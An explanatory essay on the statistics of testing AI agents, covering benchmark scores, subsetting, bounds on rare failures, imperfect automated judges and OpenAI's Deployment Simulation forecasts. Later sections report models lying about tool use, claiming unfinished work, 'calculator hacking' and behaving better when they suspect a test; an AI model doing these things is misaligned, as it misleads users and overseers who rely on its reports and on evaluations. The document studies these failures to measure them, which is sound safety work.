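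Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability score because a terrible outcome 1% of the time would barely affect an average. Their separate safety score has a similar weakness. It multiplies the chance of breaking a rule by the severity, which runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for the worst, and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that does something catastrophic in 1% of tasks would still score 0.99. The scale also treats a catastrophe as only four times as bad as a minor violation, while the booking company thought a lost holiday was a thousand times as bad as a failed lookup. Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating any decline in safety as a hard constraint. This avoids trading safety against accuracy, but someone still has to decide how large a decline is worth acting on.

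### The case for testing everything

One response to the faults of a single score is to publish many scores. In 2022, Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford University released HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models. It is a grid whose rows are scenarios, such as answering questions or summarizing news articles, and whose columns are metrics. Besides accuracy, the metrics include calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The aim was to test every model under the same conditions, so that readers could see its weak spots and which combinations of scenario and metric nobody had tested.

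Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks and found scores for only 7.6% of the possible combinations. Developers publish many scores, such as the 43 rows of benchmark results released with Kimi K2.5 and the 40 with Qwen3.5, but they choose different benchmarks and run them differently. Changing the software that runs a benchmark can move a score by more than five points. Someone comparing two models on a rare kind of task will often find no published score for one of them.

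Filling the grid would be expensive. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, the evaluations that developers and users run can cost up to thousands of dollars and take up to several days. Agents cost more to test than models that answer a single question, because each task is a long conversation with a simulated customer, which also costs money to run. In 2024, Yao and colleagues paid $0.38 per retail task for the agent and $0.23 for the customer. One run of all 115 tasks would cost about $70, and the eight runs needed for pass^8 about $560. Li and colleagues needed 10,140 conversations per model to run 507 tasks 20 times. At the 2024 price, that would cost about $6,200 per model, though prices and task lengths have changed since.

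### The case for testing very little

Much of that money may buy information that developers already have, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two numbers per model account for more than 90% of the variation between models on the benchmarks they share. Their method gives each model two numbers and each benchmark two weights, and predicts a score by multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. It uses a transformed scale that spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. With results from five benchmarks, it predicted a model's other scores with a median error of 3.9 points. For models released after the data used to make the prediction, the median error was 4.8 points.

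That is impressive, given that rerunning the same test can change a score by one to three points. But half of the errors are larger than the median, and a developer choosing between two models with similar scores needs more accurate predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos accept that a predictable benchmark is still useful, since running it can show where a model fails and whether the questions were in its training data.

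Other researchers shrink the benchmarks themselves. Perlitz and colleagues, for example, reported in 2024 that evaluators could cut the computation for HELM by a factor of 100 with little damage to its ranking of models. Polo and colleagues' tinyBenchmarks, from the same year, uses item response theory, which exam designers developed to measure how hard each question is and how well it separates strong students from weak ones. In a common version of the theory, the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

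1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If θ equals b, the chance is one half. tinyBenchmarks fits a model of this type to the past results of many language models, which gives every question a set of numbers. It then groups questions with similar numbers and keeps the one nearest the centre of each group. A new model answers only those questions, and each answer stands in for a whole group.

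*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested several of these methods on the results of hundreds of models. It measured how far apart two models' scores on the full benchmark had to be for a small subset to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with about 12,000, no method could do this for models 3.5 points apart. For models two points apart, no ten-question subset ranked them correctly more than 65% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. With 500 questions, several methods were right more than 90% of the time, but so was picking questions at random. In general, the methods beat random selection with very small subsets, but their advantage had mostly disappeared by about 250 questions.

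For agents, the error of a random subset depends heavily on the benchmark. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) reports that keeping 2% of the tasks gave an average error of about 3 points on one agent benchmark and about 22 on another. With half the tasks, the errors were 0.4 and 2.9 points. Two per cent of a small benchmark is a handful of tasks, so a developer needs to check the number of tasks kept as well as the percentage.

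### What a small subset loses

A subset can predict the full score well and still be useless for finding rare failures. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, of which 20 are about irreversible cancellations. A random subset of 100 questions has about an 18% chance of including any of them. If a model fails all 20, its full score drops by only 0.2 points, far less than the prediction error of any of these methods, so checking how well the subset predicts the average would not reveal the problem.

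Choosing questions by past results can make this worse. A question about cancelling a group reservation may be grouped with one about baggage fees because earlier models got both right. If tinyBenchmarks keeps only the baggage question, a new model that handles baggage well but cancels the wrong reservation will get full credit for both. Choosing questions by how well they measure ability causes a similar problem. In item response theory, the information a question gives about ability is a²P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. With the same a, a question that a model gets right 99% of the time gives about one twenty-fifth as much information as one it gets right half the time. It makes sense to drop the easier question when measuring ability, but a safety tester may be looking for the 1% of wrong answers.

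The two-number summary has the same limit. Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same average on the tasks by Li and colleagues. Opus 5 is 18 points behind on bookings but ahead in the other four domains, so a prediction based on overall strength would be unlikely to show that gap. A tester can make sure a slice is covered by drawing a fixed number of questions from it, as Yauney and colleagues did with the subjects in MMLU-Pro in one of their random methods. This works only for slices that somebody has already labelled.

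### More tasks or more runs

A tester with money for 1,000 runs could try 1,000 tasks once each or 100 tasks ten times each. Trying 1,000 tasks once each is better for estimating an average, which can be proved in a few lines of algebra.

Let pᵢ be the agent's chance of success on task i, and suppose the tester draws tasks at random from a large pool. Call the variance of pᵢ between tasks B. A single run of task i is a success or a failure, with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and W is the average of that quantity over all tasks. If the tester picks one task and averages k runs of it, repetition reduces only the second kind of variation, so the variance of the result is B + W/k. Averaging over m independently chosen tasks divides everything by m:

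variance of the mean = B/m + W/(mk)

The total number of runs is N = mk. Substituting m = N/k turns the formula into (kB + W)/N. With N fixed, only kB changes, and it grows with every extra repeat. The best choice is therefore k = 1, unless every task is equally hard, when B is zero and the choice of k makes no difference.

Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time on half the tasks and 45% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is 70%, B is 0.0625 and W is 0.1475. The table shows the standard error of the estimated average for four ways to allocate 1,000 runs.

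| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8 |

A tester who ran each task five times would need about 438 tasks, or 2,190 runs, to match the precision of 1,000 tasks run once each.

The comparison assumes that running a new task costs the same as repeating an old one. If someone has to write the new task first, repeats become more attractive. If each task costs c to write and r to run, the best number of runs per task is the square root of Wc/(Br). In the example, that is about five runs per task if a task costs $10 to write and $1 to run. Measuring pass^k, or finding out whether a failure happens every time or only occasionally, always requires repeats.

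### When every task must be covered

New tasks also stop helping once a developer who wants the score on a fixed benchmark has run every task in it. B then contributes no error, and all the remaining uncertainty comes from how results vary between runs of the same tasks.

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, studied that situation with 880 programming tasks from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. For each of 16 model configurations, they had five recorded runs per task, or 4,400 results, and treated the average as the true score. They then limited themselves to 1,100 results per configuration and compared two ways of choosing them. The first drew all 1,100 at random from the 4,400. The second took one random run of each of the 880 tasks, then a second run of 220 randomly chosen tasks.

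The second plan gave better estimates, cutting the average squared error by a median of 87%. It includes at least one run of every task, whereas a purely random draw misses all five runs of about 24% of the tasks. The repeats show how far to trust the estimate. If the two runs of a task nearly always agree, a score based on one run per task must be close to the full score, so the tester can justify a narrower confidence interval (a range that contains the full score in, say, 95% of such samples). Without repeats, the tester can't know that the unseen runs would have agreed, so the interval has to stay wide even if the estimate is perfect. With repeats, the 95% interval was narrower on average than the random draw's in 15 of the 16 configurations, by a median of 30.6%.

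For a tester who must cover every task, Cheng and colleagues recommend running each task once and repeating a random subset. The tester must choose which tasks to repeat before seeing any results, because their guarantee doesn't cover repeats chosen in response to surprising results. Repeating a quarter of the tasks gave nearly all the benefit. At budgets that allowed two runs of every task, the interval was again about 32% narrower than the random draw's, this time in 14 configurations instead of 15.

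The advice doesn't carry over well to agents. In tests where each run consisted of up to two complete agent attempts, the same method gave narrower intervals than random sampling in only 6 of 144 conditions. Cheng and colleagues also tried skipping a few tasks to allow more repeats on LiveCodeBench at four small budgets, and the intervals were wider than those from a random draw in all 16 configurations. They warn, too, against reading a narrow interval as a safety guarantee. If 220 pairs of runs all agree, the average is probably about right, but an agent that does something disastrous once in 10,000 runs would almost certainly produce the same 220 agreements.

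### Why one number survives

One number is easier to use than 43 when a company has to decide, for example, which model to buy or whether to release an update. Rabanser and colleagues also point out that an average success rate gives developers a clear target to optimise. If customers look mainly at that average, a developer has little reason to work on rare cases, because even a large improvement there hardly changes the average, as with the booking agent's cancellations.

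Developers also report most of the scores for leading models themselves, and independent checks arrive weeks or months after release, according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026). By then many customers have already chosen a model. A developer can decide which benchmarks to announce, how long to let the model think, and whether to mention that a result came from a single run. Developers can make these choices honestly and may have good reasons for them, but the scores they announce are more likely to be the flattering ones.

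Publishing the pass rate for each slice, with the number of tasks and runs behind it, would take developers little extra work, since they need those figures to calculate the average anyway. The booking company could then apply its own weights. But a typical benchmark has only a handful of cancellation tasks, so the company still couldn't tell an agent that never cancels the wrong reservation from one that does so 5% of the time.

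## How many tests does it take to rule out a rare failure?

The booking company could write its own cancellation tests and run them until it felt safe. But an agent that gets 5% of cancellations wrong still has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of passing 20 tests in a row. It takes 59 tests for the chance of passing them all to fall below 5%.

### The rule of three

If a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is

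(1 − p)ⁿ

To turn a clean result into a limit on p, testers usually set this chance equal to 5% and solve. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on a system's failure rate after n tests without a failure, because a system with a higher rate would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. The 99% bound is 4.6/n. If the system fails exactly one test, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n.

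If 1,000 tests produce no failures, the bound is therefore 0.3%, or one failure in 333. If 100,000 tests produce none, it is 0.003%, or one in about 33,000. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) does the same calculation for OpenAI models that answered about 100,000 public chatbot conversations. A failure with a true rate of about 0.003% had a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

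Even a failure that happens once in ten million answers can matter, because ChatGPT would produce it about 260 times a day at its June 2025 volume. The chance of seeing such a failure in a million samples is 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000, or about 10%. A tester would need about 30 million samples for a 95% chance.

The bound is also easy to mistake for an estimate. Drug companies use the rule for side effects that nobody observed in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make some of these side effects look more common than they are. Even a booking agent that never fails gets an upper bound of about 14% on its failure rate after passing 20 tests, because so few tests were run.

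A test counts towards n only if it could reveal the failure. The company's proportional sample of 1,000 requests contained one cancellation, and passing a single test rules out only failure rates above 95%. To show that the agent gets fewer than 0.1% of cancellations wrong, the company would need it to pass about 3,000 cancellation tests without a failure. A proportional sample would need about 3 million requests to include that many.

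### Aircraft and cars

Safety engineers faced this limit long before today's chatbots. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), written at NASA, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Ten thousand copies running at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate precisely.

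Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut called a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to a program's failure rate as programmers remove bugs and then extends the curve. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.08% after the sixth. According to the fitted curve, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

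A target that strict can sound absurd, but aircraft fly for a great many hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that one catastrophic failure per billion hours still means about a 10% chance of at least one in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They used Bayesian statistics, in which a tester starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as results come in. For a tester who starts with no useful belief, the chance that a system will run for another t hours, after t₀ hours without a failure, is

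t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a tester who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first observe a billion hours without failure. The same reasoning applies to separate tests. If the booking agent passes 1,000 realistic cancellation tests, it has only about an even chance of handling the next 1,000, one month's worth, without a mistake.

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report on self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

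Real cars will sometimes kill people, so measuring their death rate takes even more miles. To estimate a rate to within a fraction δ of its value, with 95% confidence, a tester must observe about (1.96/δ)² failures, which is 96 for a precision of 20%. At the human rate, a tester would expect 96 deaths in 8.8 billion miles. To have an 80% chance of showing that cars 20% safer than human drivers are in fact safer, a developer would need about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years with the same fleet. The booking company has an easier job because its agent fails much more often. If the agent gets 5% of cancellations wrong, the company would expect 96 failures in about 1,900 tests.

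### Ways around the limit

Testers can run fewer tests if they count a milder event that happens more often. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash, would be enough to show that self-driving cars match those rates. But inferring a low death rate from a low crash rate assumes that crashes turn deadly as often for self-driving cars as for people. That would be wrong for a car that avoids scrapes in car parks but not high-speed collisions, and only the crash records of driverless fleets can show whether the assumption holds.

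The booking company could count how often its agent opens the wrong reservation, which does no harm unless the agent then cancels it. Suppose one in ten of these slips leads to a wrongful cancellation. Then 3,000 tests without a slip, which limit the slip rate to 0.1%, would limit the rate of wrongful cancellations to 0.01%. If a new version of the agent checks with customers less often, and half of its slips lead to wrongful cancellations, the same test results would limit that rate only to 0.05%.

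Testers can also use evidence from before the tests, such as the record of earlier products. If a developer's last n products all met a demanding target, and the tester knew nothing else, the chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Even after ten successes out of ten, the next product has about an 8% chance of falling short. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that somebody verified the old ones' success. As Littlewood and Strigini note, nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. Strong prior beliefs can make up for a lack of tests, but then the tests contribute little. In one of their examples, a tester who runs a system for 1,000 hours without failure and wants even odds of a million more must more or less believe beforehand that the system will last that long.

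Engineers can also add safeguards around the software so that it doesn't have to be so reliable. Guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate protection. The booking company could delay every cancellation by a day and send the customer a message. If the agent gets one cancellation in 1,000 wrong and customers overlook one message in 100, only one cancellation in 100,000 should go through by mistake.

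That multiplication assumes that the two failures are independent. But two similar bookings might confuse both the agent and the customer. In experiments, using several separately written versions of the same program improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply. Littlewood and Strigini explain that an input that is hard for one version is often hard for the others.

The remaining option is to run far more tests by simulating them. Butler and Finelli accepted that this could work for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a one-in-a-billion failure falls from over a million years to about 1.3 years. Developers can run many copies of a chatbot at once, so they are in a better position than the aircraft engineers. (Researchers also have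 methods that need fewer samples, which depend on assumptions of their own.)

Simulation relies on the simulated customers and databases behaving like real ones, and on the tester being able to recognise a failure. Littlewood and Strigini returned to their argument two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but thought this shifted the doubt to the test equipment and to whatever decides which outputs are correct. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of one proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for an earlier plant.

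Kalra and Paddock list simulation among the methods that could supplement road tests, but doubt that all of these methods together could establish safety before cars go on sale. They recommend pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in, which means accepting that some of the evidence will come from public use.

### What breaks the formula in AI testing

The rule of three requires independent tests, and AI developers can easily produce tests that aren't. A tester who needs 1,000 cancellation prompts might write 50 and have a language model reword each of them until there are 20 versions. If the agent always treats the 20 versions alike, the company has really run only 50 tests, and a clean result gives an upper bound of about 6% instead of 0.3%. Survey statisticians handle less extreme cases with an effective sample size:

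n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of versions of each prompt, and ρ is the correlation between the results on two versions of the same prompt. With 20 versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 tests count as about 95 independent tests, and the bound is about 3%. The tester can't estimate ρ from a clean result, because every test came out the same, and so has to use a value from earlier models or assume the worst case, ρ = 1.

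Near-duplicate tests don't distort an overall failure rate if real users repeat themselves just as much. In the public conversations that Sheahan and Carroll used, 3% of the samples were only a greeting. If 3% of real conversations are also just greetings, those 3,000 or so tests belong in the count. But they provide almost no information about how a model handles harder requests.

The formula also assumes that the tests have the same mix of requests as real use. Suppose the booking agent passes 100,000 varied tests, which gives a bound of 0.003%, but none of the tests involves a group reservation. If one in 1,000 real requests is for a group reservation, and the agent gets 5% of those wrong, they alone produce a failure rate of 0.005%. This exceeds the bound because the bound accounts only for chance in drawing the sample, not for types of request that the tests leave out.

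Sheahan and Carroll could measure this problem because OpenAI also has estimates from real traffic. The public conversations they used, mostly short chats from 2023 and 2024, predicted the rates of ordinary chat failures fairly well. For six kinds of failure in agents' work, such as misrepresenting what the agent had completed, the errors were about 37 times larger. Adding more chats of the same kind and age would not have fixed those errors.

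A clean record also applies only to the version that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that programmers who repair a fault may introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could be. The only way they saw to regain confidence was to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble. Retraining can also change a model's behaviour in ways its developer doesn't intend, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. If the booking company switches to a new version every month, each version will handle about 1,000 real cancellations. Even if none of them goes wrong, the company can't get the bound for a single version below 0.3% from its records of use. It can combine records from different versions only by assuming that the updates did not affect cancellations.

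### When the judge makes mistakes

All of these calculations assume the tester knows which outputs failed. An automated judge misses some failures and flags some good outputs. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of good outputs it flags.

The rule of three gives a weaker bound when the judge misses some failures. If a judge has a TPR of 50% and never raises a false alarm, 100,000 tests without a flag give a bound of 0.006% instead of 0.003%, because the judge would have missed half of any failures. If the judge's instructions don't cover the failure, as with flattery in the GPT-4o tests, no number of tests gives any bound. Medical trials that report no side effects have a similar problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

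False alarms can far outnumber rare failures, as in OpenAI's comparison with disease screening. If 10 of 100,000 outputs are failures, a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good outputs will flag nine failures and about 1,000 good outputs. A tester who trusts these labels will report a failure rate of about 1%, 100 times the true rate.

Subtracting the expected 1,000 false alarms doesn't solve the problem, because their number typically varies by about 32 between samples, far more than the nine real failures. Health officials face the same difficulty when they try to show that a disease has almost disappeared. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* gives a formula for the largest number of positive tests that still supports such a claim. With the judge's figures and 95% confidence, the limit is about 957 flags. A model that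 never failed would have only about a 9% chance of getting 957 or fewer.

The usual remedy is to have people label some of the outputs, so that the tester can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them. If θ is the true failure rate and q is the share of outputs that the judge flags, then q = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × FPR. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

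This correction works well for common failures but poorly for rare ones. Suppose the false positive rate (FPR) is 1%, but we estimate it from human labels as 0.9%. If the true failure rate is 10%, the corrected estimate is 10.1%. If the true failure rate is 0.01%, the corrected estimate is 0.12%, about 12 times too high. At that same failure rate, estimating the FPR as 1.1% would make the corrected estimate negative.

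Mistakes of that size are unavoidable with a small labelled set. An FPR based on 1,000 good outputs is typically off by about 0.3 percentage points. To estimate the 0.01% failure rate to within half its value, people would have to label about 19 million good outputs for the FPR alone. They could get the same precision without a judge by labelling about 154,000 outputs.

Newer methods make better use of the labels. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average over a large set of outputs and adds the average difference between human and judge labels on a small one. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the failure rate, TPR and FPR together, choosing the values that make all the observed labels most likely. It restricts TPR and FPR to ranges that the human labels support. This can bias the estimate slightly, but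 it keeps a few odd labels from making it badly wrong.

Their method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The improvement was greatest when human labels were scarce. But a 30% cut in squared error makes the typical error only about 16% smaller, which helps little when the error is many times the failure rate.

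Scarce labels make the TPR especially hard to measure, because testers can measure it only on real failures. If one output in 10,000 is a failure, a random set of 1,000 labelled outputs has about a 10% chance of containing any. Testers could add known failures to the set, but then they must assume that the judge catches those as often as the ones that occur naturally. Shen and colleagues also assume that the labelled outputs and the rest come from the same model and the same mix of prompts. A labelled set of an older model's worst answers would not meet that condition.

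For a failure this rare, people can remove the judge's false alarms by reading everything it flags. In the example, they would read about 1,009 outputs and find nine real failures. To estimate how many failures the judge missed, they also have to read some of the roughly 99,000 outputs it passed. If they read 1,000 of those and find no failures, the judge could still have missed nearly 300. To rule out even nine misses, as many as the judge caught, they would have to read roughly 30,000.

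## Can past conversations predict how often a new model will fail?

Developers who already have a model in use can build realistic tests from its past conversations. OpenAI does this with a method called Deployment Simulation, in which a new model answers messages that users sent to an older one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and compares its forecasts with what happened after several releases.

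### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and OpenAI wants to know how often its successor, GPT-5.4, will fail. The procedure has five steps.

1. Staff pick user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest. The part they keep is called a prefix.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply to each prefix, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
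3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
4. Staff add any important new kinds to the list, then freeze the instructions for the judge that looks for each kind. The share of replies the judge flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same judges label real conversations with GPT-5.4, and staff compare the results with the forecasts.

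A developer can test a wider range of situations by replaying more conversations, without writing prompts or guessing which ones will cause problems. But the method simulates only one reply, and real users might respond to the new model in ways that change the rest of the conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

A forecast can match the failure rate measured after release and still be wrong about the true rate. If the judge misses half of all failures both before and after release, both numbers will be half as high as they should be.

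### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were types of content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. The sample excluded enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

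The team registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made its final forecasts without knowing the results, but too late for OpenAI to use them in deciding whether to release the model. The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

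The paper measures errors as ratios. If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, a forecast of 15 and a forecast of 6.67 are both off by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI reports that the median error was also a factor of 1.5, and that the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Over the three releases, forecasts and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some of that correlation is expected, because the failures range from about one to several hundred per 100,000 replies and the common ones tend to stay common.

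A developer may care most about whether a failure will become more or less frequent. The team compared how well Deployment Simulation predicted this with how well Challenging Prompts did. Challenging Prompts is the set of real conversations that earlier models handled badly, called Production Benchmarks in OpenAI's system cards. It covers nine of the content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation got the direction right in 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7.

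Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts involved extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test couldn't show any change. OpenAI could fix this weakness by adding harder prompts. Without extremism, the simulation would score 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts would score 7 out of 10. For the 14 smaller changes, Challenging Prompts did slightly better, getting 9 right while the simulation got 8.

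The simulation did less well against a method that takes much less work, which is to assume that the new model will fail as often as the last one. The table shows six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
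| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first three rows the simulation was closer, and in the last three the old rate was. Over all 20 categories, the simulation won 11. To compare the methods formally, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p by how improbable it made the outcome. If the judge flags K of N replies, the score is

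−(K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)) / N

and lower is better. The simulation's average score was slightly worse than that of the old rates. The p-value was 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about 66% of the time. So the study gives no evidence that the simulation forecasts rates better overall.

A few common failures dominate the score, because the same percentage error counts for more when K is large. Excluding fabricated facts would have given the simulation the better average, while excluding lying about tools would have made it do much worse. Neither method seems clearly ahead.

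Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. But this grouping sorts the categories by how wrong the old rate was, and nobody knows before a release which failures will change. The simulation could still be worth running as an alarm, since OpenAI could not have learned from the old rates that lying about tools was about to triple.

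The simulation beat the rates calculated from Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). After seeing the outcomes, the team found two errors in its comparison figures, both of which had favoured the simulation. Correcting them raised this p-value from 0.006, and raised the p-value for the comparison with the old rates from 0.20. Williams and colleagues therefore say the result should not count as confirmation. The rates from Challenging Prompts were also easy to beat, because each came from a line fitted through only three earlier models.

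### Where the errors came from

The forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. That model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The actual rate for GPT-5.4 was about 21 times the forecast. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rate as GPT-5.2 would also have given an underestimate, but only by a factor of about three.

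After the release, the team could trace such errors by having GPT-5.4 reply again to prefixes from its own real conversations. This gives a third rate, which sits between the forecast and the actual one:

forecast / actual = (forecast / rate on own prefixes) × (rate on own prefixes / actual)

The first ratio on the right compares the same model in the same simulation on old and new prefixes, so it measures the effect of changed prompts. The second compares simulated and real replies to the same kind of conversation, so it measures how faithful the simulation is. The two errors can cancel. For example, if the actual rate is 10, the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own prefixes is 5 and the forecast is 10, the forecast equals the actual rate even though both ratios differ from 1 by a factor of two.

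The simulation's poor fidelity explained most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfectly faithful simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was their software for generating replies, which differed from the software that serves real users. They have since fixed the problem.

This is good news for OpenAI, because engineers can improve a simulation but can't control what people will ask. But the GPT-5.2 conversations were only a few months older than the GPT-5.4 ones. If a new model can book flights for the first time, its users will send requests that no old conversation contains, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work. Failure rates also change without a new model. In the typical category, they varied more while a single model was in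 use than from one model to the next, though OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of that. The team now thinks it should have used only the most recent conversations.

OpenAI used the method before publishing the study, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called it "still experimental" and warned that some estimates had significant biases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that by July the median fidelity error had fallen to 1.2 times for disallowed content and was 1.5 times for misaligned behaviour. Those figures come from using GPT-5.5 to replay its own conversations, so they leave out the effect of changed prompts. OpenAI had also changed the simulation so much that it could no longer fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use. A developer that keeps improving its method may never complete the fifth step unless it keeps the old version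 running long enough to score it.

The GPT-5.6 card compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that errors common to both cancel. With the GPT-5.4 data, this correction improves the forecast for harassment but worsens the one for sexual content. The simulated harassment rate fell by 3%, from 37.6 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying the same percentage fall to GPT-5.2's actual rate of 56.0 gives 54.4, much closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. For sexual content, the correction lowers the forecast from 92.1 to 81.4, when the actual rate was 110.2.

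### Failures too rare for the sample

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The team had about 200,000 conversations for each model before GPT-5.4, so a failure at that rate would appear once on average, which is too few to estimate a rate. There is also about a 37% chance that it would not appear at all. At ChatGPT's June 2025 volume, a failure at that rate would still occur in about 13,000 messages a day.

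A new kind of failure has to be more common than that, because the audit has to detect it without a description of what to look for. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit of 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations would catch any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of about 0.003% would occur 20 times on average and have a 99.5% chance of reaching ten. The audit found nothing new. This result is only as reliable as the assumption, which rests on a single known case. The audit would have caught calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, but that behaviour was fairly common.

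OpenAI still runs adversarial tests and red-team exercises for failures below the floor. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a million replays. If the failure is giving instructions for a weapon, a tester can simply ask for the instructions, in many ways, without waiting for a user to do so. (Some statistical methods also try to extend forecasts below the floor.)

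### Whether the model notices the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, is another source of error. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its measured failure rate will be too low. Many tests are easy to recognise because they look like exam questions or ask for a file with a name like solution.py.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own work came from real use or from a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% for six groups of traditional tests.

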